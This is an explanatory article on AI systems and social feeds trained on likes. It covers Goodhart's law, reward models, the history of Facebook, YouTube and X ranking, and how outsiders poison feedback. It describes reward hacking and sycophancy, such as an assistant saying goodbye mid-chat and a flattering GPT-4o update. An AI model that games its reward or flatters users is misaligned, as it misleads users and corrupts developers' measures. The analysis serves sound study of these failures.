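# AI Systems Rewarded by Likes: How the Signal Misleads Them and How Outsiders Manipulate It

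## How a system learns from likes, and where the signal can fail

Many AI systems learn from the reactions of the people who use them. For example, a chat assistant might show a heart button beside each reply. Most people never press it, but a few do when they like a reply. The developer logs which replies get hearts, trains the next version of the assistant to write more replies like those, and releases it to the same people, who go on pressing the button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which Meta tried on its Meta AI chatbot. Feeds of posts and videos have learned from clicks and likes for much longer.

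A heart is one kind of engagement signal, which is any recorded reaction to an output, such as a like, a star rating, a click, a vote or the time someone spends reading. "Like" here means any one-tap positive reaction, whether the button shows a heart, a thumb or an arrow. The developer's intended goal is something else, such as useful answers or posts that people are glad to have seen. Nobody can measure that directly for millions of people a day, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. Han and colleagues themselves call hearts a proxy and do not claim to optimise users' actual satisfaction.

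There is still a decent case for training on likes. Chat models are usually trained on grades from paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues point out that those guidelines encode what researchers think users want. The annotators' grades are therefore also a proxy for what users want, while likes come from the people the assistant is supposed to serve. The drawback is that anyone with an account has some influence over the training.

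### The two training loops

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, usually by predicting that person's reactions. The social network X describes its "For You" feed as a mix of posts from accounts that a person follows and posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere. A single transformer, the type of neural network behind chat models, ranks both. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press account of the published code, lists fifteen reactions that the model predicts for every post. Favourites, replies, reposts and dwell time are among them, and so are blocks, mutes and reports. A system of this type learns in a loop:

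1. The model estimates, from a person's history, how likely that person is to react to each candidate post in each of the possible ways.
2. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, so that a post's score is Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of reaction *i* and *wᵢ* its weight.
3. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores.
4. The platform records what the person does with them.
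5. The developer retrains the model on the new records.

A post's rank depends much on the weight given to each reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a report −100. One post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so its score is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.14. A second post, the kind that starts arguments, has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so its score is 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.19. The second post ranks first, although fewer people like it and five times as many report it. This can happen even if the model predicts every reaction perfectly. The platform also records reactions only to posts that it showed, so a post that the model wrongly ranks low may never get the reactions that would correct the mistake.

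A chat model writes its outputs instead of picking them from a stock, and during training it produces huge numbers of new replies that no user will ever see or rate. The developer therefore first trains a reward model, which learns from past feedback to predict how a new output would be rated, and uses its prediction as the reward. The reward model that Han and colleagues built reads a reply together with up to ten turns of the conversation, and returns the probability *p* that the reply gets a heart. Its training minimizes −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is 1 for a reply with a heart and 0 for a reply without one. This penalty is large when the model gives a high probability to a reply that got no heart, or a low probability to a reply that got one.

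Only about one in a thousand Meta AI messages gets a heart, so the team raised the share of hearted messages to a tenth of the million training examples. A model trained on this mixture will overestimate the chance of a heart unless someone corrects for the changed proportion. The error matters little when the model's scores are used for training, because training depends only on which of two replies scores higher.

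The assistant itself changes during preference tuning, which adjusts a language model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In Meta's version, the chat model drafts four replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the chat model slightly towards the highest-scoring reply. This repeats with new prompts for about 10,000 rounds. A penalty grows as the model's output moves further from the starting model's. Meta also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety alongside the one for hearts.

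During this training, the chat model earns reward for hearts predicted by a reward model, not hearts given by users, so the reward model's errors become ways to earn more reward. Behaviour that earns reward without serving the intended goal is called reward hacking. In Meta's case, the version of the assistant whose training gave hearts the most weight started saying goodbye in the middle of conversations.

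### Why a good measure goes bad

Economists and social scientists described the underlying problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, warned that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". This is the original form of Goodhart's law. The popular wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

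The older version is more useful for likes because it concerns a correlation. A developer may find in the logs that people who give hearts also tend to come back the next week. But those logs date from before the assistant was trained to collect hearts, so they can't show whether the correlation will survive that training.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell described a related problem, now known as Campbell's law. The more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody has bad intentions, but Campbell's law adds that attaching consequences to a measure attracts people who do. One of his examples came from Soviet industry, where a nail factory with a target in tonnes made the largest nails and a factory with a target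 in units made the smallest. He also expected that once opinion surveys decided the fate of local services, political organisations would campaign for particular answers and there would be efforts comparable to stuffing a ballot box, a problem similar to the manipulation of likes.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which the link between a goal *G* and a proxy *M* can break:

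- Regressional: whoever selects for a high *M* also selects for the noise in it. The reply with the most hearts last month is probably good, and probably also reached people in a generous mood.
- Extremal: a very high *M* can lie in territory where the old relationship between *M* and *G* no longer holds. In ordinary chats a kind word goes with a satisfied user, but the logs contain nothing like an assistant that puts four compliments into every reply.
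- Causal: the developer's own intervention severs the link. A pop-up that asks for a heart before the chat closes will bring in more hearts for the same answers.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal takes advantage of the developer's reliance on *M*. A seller gets his friends to heart every reply that recommends his product.

The regressional variant is unavoidable, since no proxy is exact, but it is fairly mild. In the simplest model, *M* = *G* + noise. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed, a reply that scores *d* above average on *M* is expected to be *d* × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_noise) above average on *G*, where σ² is the variance of each part. With equal variances, a reply that scores two points above average is on average one point better than the average reply. Choosing the higher-scoring reply therefore still helps on average, though by less than the difference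 in scores. Noise of this kind cannot cause the worse form of overoptimisation, in which a developer pushes the proxy so far that the intended goal declines. If usefulness falls while hearts rise, one of the other variants is probably the cause.

The variants can be hard to tell apart by measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Tuning against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper classifies this as causal but predicts that it will look much like the regressional variant in the paper's experiments.

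The same paper uses "adversarial" for cases where the trained model itself manipulates the proxy. It describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this, and cautions against extrapolating its results to systems that could. With likes, the more immediate adversary is an outsider, meaning a person or group who can send or steer feedback but has no access to the system's code or training data. Some outsiders act for their own reasons, while others respond to an incentive the platform created, such as posters who buy likes because the platform pays them for each one they receive. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses to a platform's own incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

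### Four places where the signal can fail

The four variants describe mechanisms. A developer with a misbehaving assistant also needs to know where in the pipeline to look, and for that it helps to take the noise term apart. For a given kind of reply, let *G* be how well it serves people, *R* the rate at which genuine users would heart it, *D* the rate of hearts in the recorded data, and *M* the reward model's prediction, with all four on one scale. Then

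*M* − *G* = (*R* − *G*) + (*D* − *R*) + (*M* − *D*).

Each bracket represents a separate failure, and fixing one does little to fix the others. The equation omits a fourth failure, which is that *R* and *G* may change in response to what the system does.

People's reactions do not always match what serves them. This gap, *R* − *G*, exists even when every heart is sincere. For example, users seldom reward a refusal, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes marked down entirely appropriate refusals. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, is another example. Collecting more hearts or building a better reward model does not close the gap, because it remains even when the model predicts reactions correctly.

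The gap *D* − *R* opens when recorded reactions do not come from genuine users but from bots or organised groups trying to steer the system. Researchers on recommender systems call one form of this shilling, or a fake-profile attack, in which someone adds invented users or ratings to raise or lower an item. Feedback poisoning is the wider practice of giving deliberately misleading feedback so that a system trained on it changes in a chosen direction. This is a concern because hearts are rare. At one heart per thousand messages, a million messages carry about a thousand hearts, and three hundred planted ones would make up nearly a quarter of the new total. Whether that would be enough to change a model is an empirical question.

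The gap *M* − *D* is the reward model's error in predicting reactions. The reward model is trained on a limited set of conversations, so its predictions for others can be wrong, and preference tuning steers the chat model towards replies it overrates. It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from this gap or the first. The reward model of Han and colleagues was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. If users heart true and false replies equally often, the model predicted their reactions well and the problem is what users reward. If users heart true replies more often, the model failed to predict that preference. A developer can find out which is the case by fact-checking a sample of replies and comparing the heart rates of true and false ones, and should do so before spending money on a bigger reward model.

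The system's outputs change the people who react to them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the causal variant, someone who builds many windmills based on a wind map can alter the wind enough to make the map wrong. Similarly, an assistant that praises every question might accustom its users to praise until a plain, correct answer seems cold to them. Their likes would still be sincere and the reward model still accurate, and a chart of likes over time would look like progress. This is the hardest of the four variants to notice from the feedback alone, because the users' standards have shifted along with the assistant's answers.

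Only the second failure needs an adversary. The other three can happen even when every user is honest, so a developer who removes every fake account has dealt with only one bracket of the equation. But outsiders can exploit those three as well. A poster who notices that outrage gets replies can write outrage and let genuine users react to it, and no filter for fake accounts will catch him. Feeds are more exposed to this than chat assistants, because outsiders supply both the items in a feed and the reactions to them. With a chat assistant, they supply the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes the replies.

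Someone who must decide whether to train on likes, or judge a system that already does, has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which reactions come closest to the intended goal, and what happened on platforms that rewarded them?
2. What will the system learn to favour once those reactions become its reward?
3. Does the system influence the people who rate it, and so inflate its own later ratings?
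4. How many accounts or ratings would an outsider need to move an item in a recommender or a ranking?
5. How many would it take to change what a language model writes?
6. Which protections make manipulation more expensive, and how much honest feedback do they throw away?
7. What evidence, apart from the ratings, should be able to stop a release? OpenAI needed an answer in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering.

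## Choosing which reactions to reward: the record of recommender systems

Feeds have rewarded clicks, likes and comments for well over a decade, and several large platforms changed which reactions they reward after seeing the results. Their experience is the best available guide to choosing a signal now.

A ranked feed usually scores each post by a weighted sum of its predicted reactions, Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of a reaction and *wᵢ* is its weight. For example, hypothetical post A has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If both reactions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055 and B scores 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.050, so A ranks first. If the comment's weight rises to 15, A scores 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125 and B scores 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47, so B ranks first. The order changes once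 a comment counts for more than 1.2 likes.

Most platforms want the weights that best keep people coming back, which they call retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who had no agreed method for finding those weights. An experiment can compare only a few sets of weights, because each set needs a large group of users for a long time. Five reactions with four possible weights each make 1,024 sets. Records of past behaviour are easier to analyse, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that aren't recorded. The workshop's evidence also needs some care, because several authors work for platforms and outsiders can't check much of what the participants reported.

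Reactions can shape a product through launch decisions and targets as well as ranking weights. Platforms use A/B tests to decide whether to launch a new version. These tests assign users at random to two or more versions and compare the results, typically for a week or two. Teams also have targets for the next six to twelve months, and there are company-wide goals, such as the number of daily visitors. A developer can therefore leave likes out of the ranking formula and still select for them by launching whichever version collects more. A claim that a system doesn't optimise for likes may cover only some of these decisions.

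### Clicks and watch time

Clicks are plentiful and immediate, and people seldom click on a video they don't want to see. In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system to maximise the number of video views, and views went up a lot. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director at YouTube, told Tandon in an interview for Businessworld that when his team looked at whole sessions, some of those with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. One man who wanted to watch a boxing match clicked on four videos before he reached any footage of the fight, because they had misleading titles and thumbnails and showed people talking about it. Each of these videos still counted as a view, so the system had learned to recommend more like them.

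People click before they have seen a video, so clicks measure how attractive its title and thumbnail are. Watch time accumulates after the click. In March 2012 YouTube switched its main metric from views to watch time, and views fell by almost 20% in a day. Goodrow called it a scary moment because the whole company had been working to raise that number. Watch time then rose by more than it had after any earlier change except one, and most of the misleading thumbnails began to disappear. Cunningham and colleagues cite the switch as public evidence that longer engagements are better for retention than clicks.

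Creators quickly changed their videos based on guesses about the formula. In a blog post about the change, YouTube said some creators had told it they were making videos shorter, so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics might backfire, since the system favoured videos that led to a longer visit overall.

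Watch time is a flawed signal too, because people spend time on things they later regret. In a later post for YouTube, Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. By 2015, sensationalist tabloid videos had also started to appear on homepages. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. One resulting measure is "valued watchtime". YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos that get four or five. Few viewers respond, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against real ratings that it kept out of the training data.

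For two of these changes, a two-week A/B test would probably have favoured the worse option. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook ran a similar test in reverse, removing several quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. Such scores rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example by marking it as clickbait. After a month this group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users did, but after two years its members were less active. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these results, take them as evidence that quality measures often help retention in the long run even when they reduce engagement at first.

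### Comments and emoji reactions

A comment takes more effort than a click, and platform staff at the workshop thought high-effort reactions were generally a better guide to retention. Facebook had another reason to reward them, because by late 2017 its users were commenting, liking and resharing less. The company decided to rank posts by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* uses internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen to describe how Facebook set the metric's weights.

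The staff had little more than a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, to estimate how much the extra feedback would increase posting. The weights therefore reflected what encourages people to post at least as much as what readers want to see. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

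At launch, a like counted for 1 point and a comment that Facebook considered significant counted for 30. A significant comment needed only about five different words, so a short insult could count as much as thirty likes. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. It multiplied them by 0.3 for strangers, so a stranger's significant comment still counted for 9 points.

By Facebook's own measures, the change increased comments and likes between users during 2018, along with daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. However, in April 2018 Facebook found that it was losing daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a different mix, with more video, in eleven countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for the metric no longer increased visits.

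Comments are a problematic reward because people write them to object as well as to approve. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher looked at posts that linked to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher compared the feed to fast food and warned that some publishers would exploit this pattern at their audience's expense.

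Political parties in Europe told Facebook that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically, and that they already felt obliged to publish far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an obvious motive to blame a platform for their attacks on opponents, but Facebook's own researcher had identified the same incentive a few months earlier. Nieman Lab (2021) also recalls a 2019 report from outside the company that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

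The angry reaction was one of five emoji that Facebook had added beside the like button. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces its weight through the same internal documents. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji as five likes. It wanted people to use the new buttons, and it tended to give new features high weights for that reason. Mark Zuckerberg encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more of it.

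| When | Reaction | Weight in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Any of the five emoji | 5 |
| First half of 2018 | Emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| First half of 2018 | Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| First half of 2018 | Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |
| 2018, after a first cut | Any of the emoji | 4 |
| 2020, after a second cut | Any of the emoji | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | "Angry" | 0 |
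| Autumn 2020 | "Love" and "sad" | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for the emoji that appeared most on such posts, but Facebook dropped the worldwide change at the last minute because it would have meant treating some emotions as better than others. Equal weights also involved a judgment, because they counted angry reactions as requests for more, although many people used the button to complain. When Facebook finally set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not change.

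But the angry emoji has probably received too much of the blame. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the extra weight applied to all the new emoji and that a headline about anger hides this. The totals also suggest that anger was not the main driver. In 2020 people pressed "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry reactions added about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of what likes alone contributed. They could still strongly affect the ranking of posts that attracted many of them, but for most posts the weight of 30 on comments must have mattered far more.

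Facebook's penalties were also too weak to hold back its highest-scoring posts. An average post scored a few hundred points, but the formula had no upper limit and a few posts scored as high as a billion. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the score, but a post millions of times ahead of its competitors still outranked them. Live videos, which Facebook wanted to promote, could get a weight of up to 600. Until the changes of 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as 15 likes, and people exploited this to push posts up the feed.

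In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote posts about politics, and two other platforms at the workshop reported special ranking rules for political and health content. Treating these topics differently makes sense if the meaning of a comment depends on the post. A comment on a photograph of a friend's baby is probably friendly, while one on a post about an election may well be the start of a quarrel.

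### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Most of the evidence on Facebook comes from inside the company, and much of it compares posts with other posts. It doesn't establish how much the ranking is to blame, since people may see angry posts because they follow angry accounts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

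In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed together in random order. They judged which emotions the author was expressing, described how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said which way the tweet leaned, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Some people took part up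 to four times, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility expressed by authors towards their own political opponents | +0.24 |
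| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The standard deviation describes how much people's chronological timelines differ from each other. If those differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the tweets in a typical ranked timeline express more anger than those in about 68% of chronological ones. The ranking also increased sadness and anxiety, both in the tweets and in the readers. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform would not keep a ranking that drove people away. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier.

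The results on preference matter most for someone choosing a reward. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, so the engagement model had learned something about what they wanted. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. Twitter's experiments had shown that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. A developer with only those results would have had no reason to suspect that people did not want the political tweets the model chose.

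Milli and colleagues then took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. These timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. People may prefer attacks they agree with, so asking them what they want to see does not remove the problem. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that attacked neither side, hostile tweets became much rarer, and readers did not get more tweets from their own side.

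The audit has limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and all had agreed to install a browser extension. They paid attention to every tweet they rated, which people rarely do while scrolling. The researchers also compared the two timelines at a single moment, so they could not measure how the ranking had already influenced what people posted and whom they followed. If users had learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded them, the chronological timeline would be angrier too, and the audit would understate the ranking's full effect.

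### X's ranking in 2026

X has since replaced the ranking model. Elon Musk said the feed has been "purely AI" since November, Social Media Today reported in January 2026. The final step is still a weighted sum. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counts 18 predicted probabilities and one further measure in the published code, four of them with negative weights. A post therefore loses points if it is likely to make people block its author. The code also lowers the scores of posts from accounts a person doesn't follow, and of further posts by an author already in the feed.

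Negative weights are an improvement on Facebook's early formula, in which every reaction counted in a post's favour. But they work only if people use buttons such as "block". If someone writes furious replies every evening and never blocks anyone, the model gets plenty of evidence that furious posts produce replies, and no blocks to count against those posts.

A study reported in August 2026 in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) again found that X's feed favours provocation. The journalist Jason Koebler, quoted in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More* (LampLighter, 2026), summed up the study as showing that the algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it". Reactions could produce this pattern without anyone at X intending it, because a model can predict replies and reading time without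 measuring whether the reader enjoys the post.

Outsiders can now examine the formula more closely than before. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the ranking code Twitter first published in 2023 as heavily redacted and incomplete, and the company did not keep its promise to update it. A much larger release in August 2026 includes the parameters that weigh the signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers can't design posts to get past them. Publishing the weights raises the same worry, because both auditors and people who write posts for reach can use them to work out which kinds of post the formula favours. Facebook has often given this as its reason for keeping its own formula secret.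 But the Polish party and the YouTube creators changed what they made without seeing a formula, so secrecy gives only partial protection.

### The case for engagement

Switching off the ranking is difficult for platforms because people then use them less. In 2020, around the US election, researchers working with Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed for three months. Average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In Twitter's long-running comparison group, which has had a chronological feed since 2016, people saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Other platforms at the workshop reported similar experiments, with effects that lasted for months or years.

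In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher in the chronological feed on Facebook and 20% higher on Instagram. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher in the chronological group. But the ranked feeds also contained quality terms that pushed such posts down, and a chronological feed loses those terms along with the engagement predictions. Comparing a whole ranking system with a largely chronological feed therefore can't show what engagement predictions would do alone.

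The most important finding for critics of engagement ranking is that the 2020 experiments did not measurably change people's political attitudes. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that Andrew Guess and his co-authors found no significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties. Large changes to a ranking have typically moved such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over about six weeks. The Twitter audit does not contradict this, because it asked people how they felt about their opponents immediately after each tweet, and brief irritation need not become a lasting opinion. On this evidence, the claim that engagement ranking polarises readers within a few months goes too far.

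The experiments can't rule out that ranking gradually changes what people post. Readers got different feeds, but all the feeds drew on the same stock of posts. If a political party publishes angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, readers with chronological feeds get those posts too, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. Ordinary A/B tests have the same limitation. To detect the effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country, or for a fairly separate community of writers and readers, and compare it with another where the ranking stays the same.

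Time spent on a site is also weaker evidence of preference than it seems, since people may stay out of habit. The share of people who choose a chronological feed when offered one is limited evidence too, because defaults strongly influence such choices. On Twitter, only between 1% and 10% chose it. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither number is a good estimate of how many people want like counts hidden.

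It is also uncertain whether bad posts attract more engagement in general. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they later say they dislike it. YouTube says it has seen no such pattern for its borderline videos, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. Data from a ranked feed can make quality and engagement look opposed even if they are unrelated among all posts, because a poor post gets into the feed only if its predicted engagement is high enough to make up for its low quality score, while a good post can get in with less. The workshop participants knew about this problem and still believed that the conflict between quality and engagement was real, mostly for political and health content and for posts that spread by resharing.

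Engagement therefore carries information about what people want, and a developer who ignores it will probably end up with a product that people use less. This information is more reliable for some subjects than others, and it becomes less reliable as content creators learn what the system rewards. In a chat assistant, the model creates the content, and preference tuning trains it to produce what gets rewarded.

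### Asking people instead

A platform can also show a short question, such as "Is this post worth your time?", beside a random sample of posts. A small minority of users produce most of the likes, but the questions can reach the other users too. A question can also be more specific than a like. If someone likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony, the platform can't tell whether they liked the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

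Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. Several reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that other models did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence about this link. There is better public evidence about the effect on quality. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

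The main difficulty is that answers are scarce, so a platform has to predict them for nearly every post it ranks. One platform put the typical correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers at about 0.2. In a simple linear model, a post whose predicted answer is one standard deviation above average is expected to get an actual answer only 0.2 standard deviations above average. The predictions may be somewhat better than this suggests, because a person's answer is a noisy measure of what they think. Accuracy can also vary widely by subject, so a platform may need to collect extra answers about politics, for example, before it can trust its predictions there.

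Small changes in the wording of a survey question make a large difference to the answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On a five-point scale, they give mostly fours and fives, so YouTube offered mainly superlatives, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A platform can also choose the question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may be a reasonable way to choose a question, but it makes the answers poor evidence that users independently share the company's view. Anyone judging a system that relies on surveys should ask which other wordings the developer tried.

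Sincere answers may not match the intended goal either. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. For news and information, the company relies on human evaluators who follow published guidelines to judge whether a video is accurate and authoritative, and it trains models to extend their judgments to other videos. Another product replaced paid raters with likes, but YouTube uses paid raters here because some goals concern whether the content is true, not what viewers think of it.

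Negative feedback is another underused signal. People press negative buttons only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but Facebook found in 2022 that a model that predicted dislikes, based on actions such as closing a post, improved the feed on several survey measures. The share of posts that people considered worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. Looking at who reacts can also help. Facebook's staff found in 2020 that comments that appealed to people of different political views tended to be much better than those that appealed to only one side.

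Surveys about the whole product are harder to use because a change to the ranking seldom shifts the results enough to detect. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a platform needs about 6,300 answers in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. One internal document described measures of sentiment towards the company as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. Only the largest platforms can hope to settle such questions with surveys, and they can't do so for every launch.

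Retention also takes months to measure, whereas a like arrives within seconds. In YouTube's tabloid experiment, the effect changed direction somewhere between the third week and the third month. Developers therefore train models to predict the slow and scarce measures from fast and plentiful ones. Several platforms use engagement as an input to the models that predict survey answers. Likes obtained dishonestly can then raise a post's predicted satisfaction score, even if nobody who answered the survey has ever seen the post.

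## Predicting what the system will learn to favour

Whichever reactions a developer rewards, training works by selection. The system produces several outputs, and the ones predicted to get the best reactions shape the next version. A developer can therefore predict part of what the system will learn by asking which outputs would be selected, and whether those outputs are actually good.

### Selecting on a proxy

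Suppose a chat model drafts several replies to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. Let each draft's proxy score be its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft averages 1.03 × 1.41 = 1.46 on the proxy. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this, and quality averages 0.73. The best of 100 drafts averages 3.55 on the proxy and 1.77 on quality. Average quality rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising as the number of drafts increases.

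This mild result fails if some outputs contain a trick that raises their proxy score and lowers their quality. For example, one draft in a thousand might contain a line of flattery that gives it a proxy score of 8 and a quality of −2.

| Drafts to choose from | Proxy, no trick | Quality, no trick | Proxy, with trick | Quality, with trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.41 |
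| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −0.42 |

With four drafts, the trick appears in only 0.4% of sets and hardly matters. With 1,000 drafts, it appears in 63% of sets, and a draft that uses it is chosen every time. The average chosen reply is then worse than one picked at random, even though the proxy score is higher than it would be without the trick.

Few developers choose among 1,000 drafts, but training repeats a small selection many times, and each round starts from the winners of the last. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.72% of a model's drafts, and drafts with the phrase always beat drafts without it. If the model copied the winners exactly, choosing the best of four drafts would raise the phrase's share to 2.8% after one round and to more than 99.9% after five. Real training changes the model much less in each round, but it can run for thousands of rounds.

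### Errors with heavy tails

Selection can also fail when the error is unrelated to quality, if very large errors are common enough. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high proxy score therefore most likely comes from fairly high quality plus a fairly large error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are not much rarer than large ones, so a very high score most likely comes from one enormous component, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into a research paper, shows that mild selection still improves quality in this case, but under very hard selection average quality falls back to where it started.

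*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this. Developers measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the new model's probability of writing a given reply, *Q* is the starting model's, and the sum runs over all replies. Choosing the best of *n* drafts moves the output by log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) for four drafts and 3.6 for a hundred.

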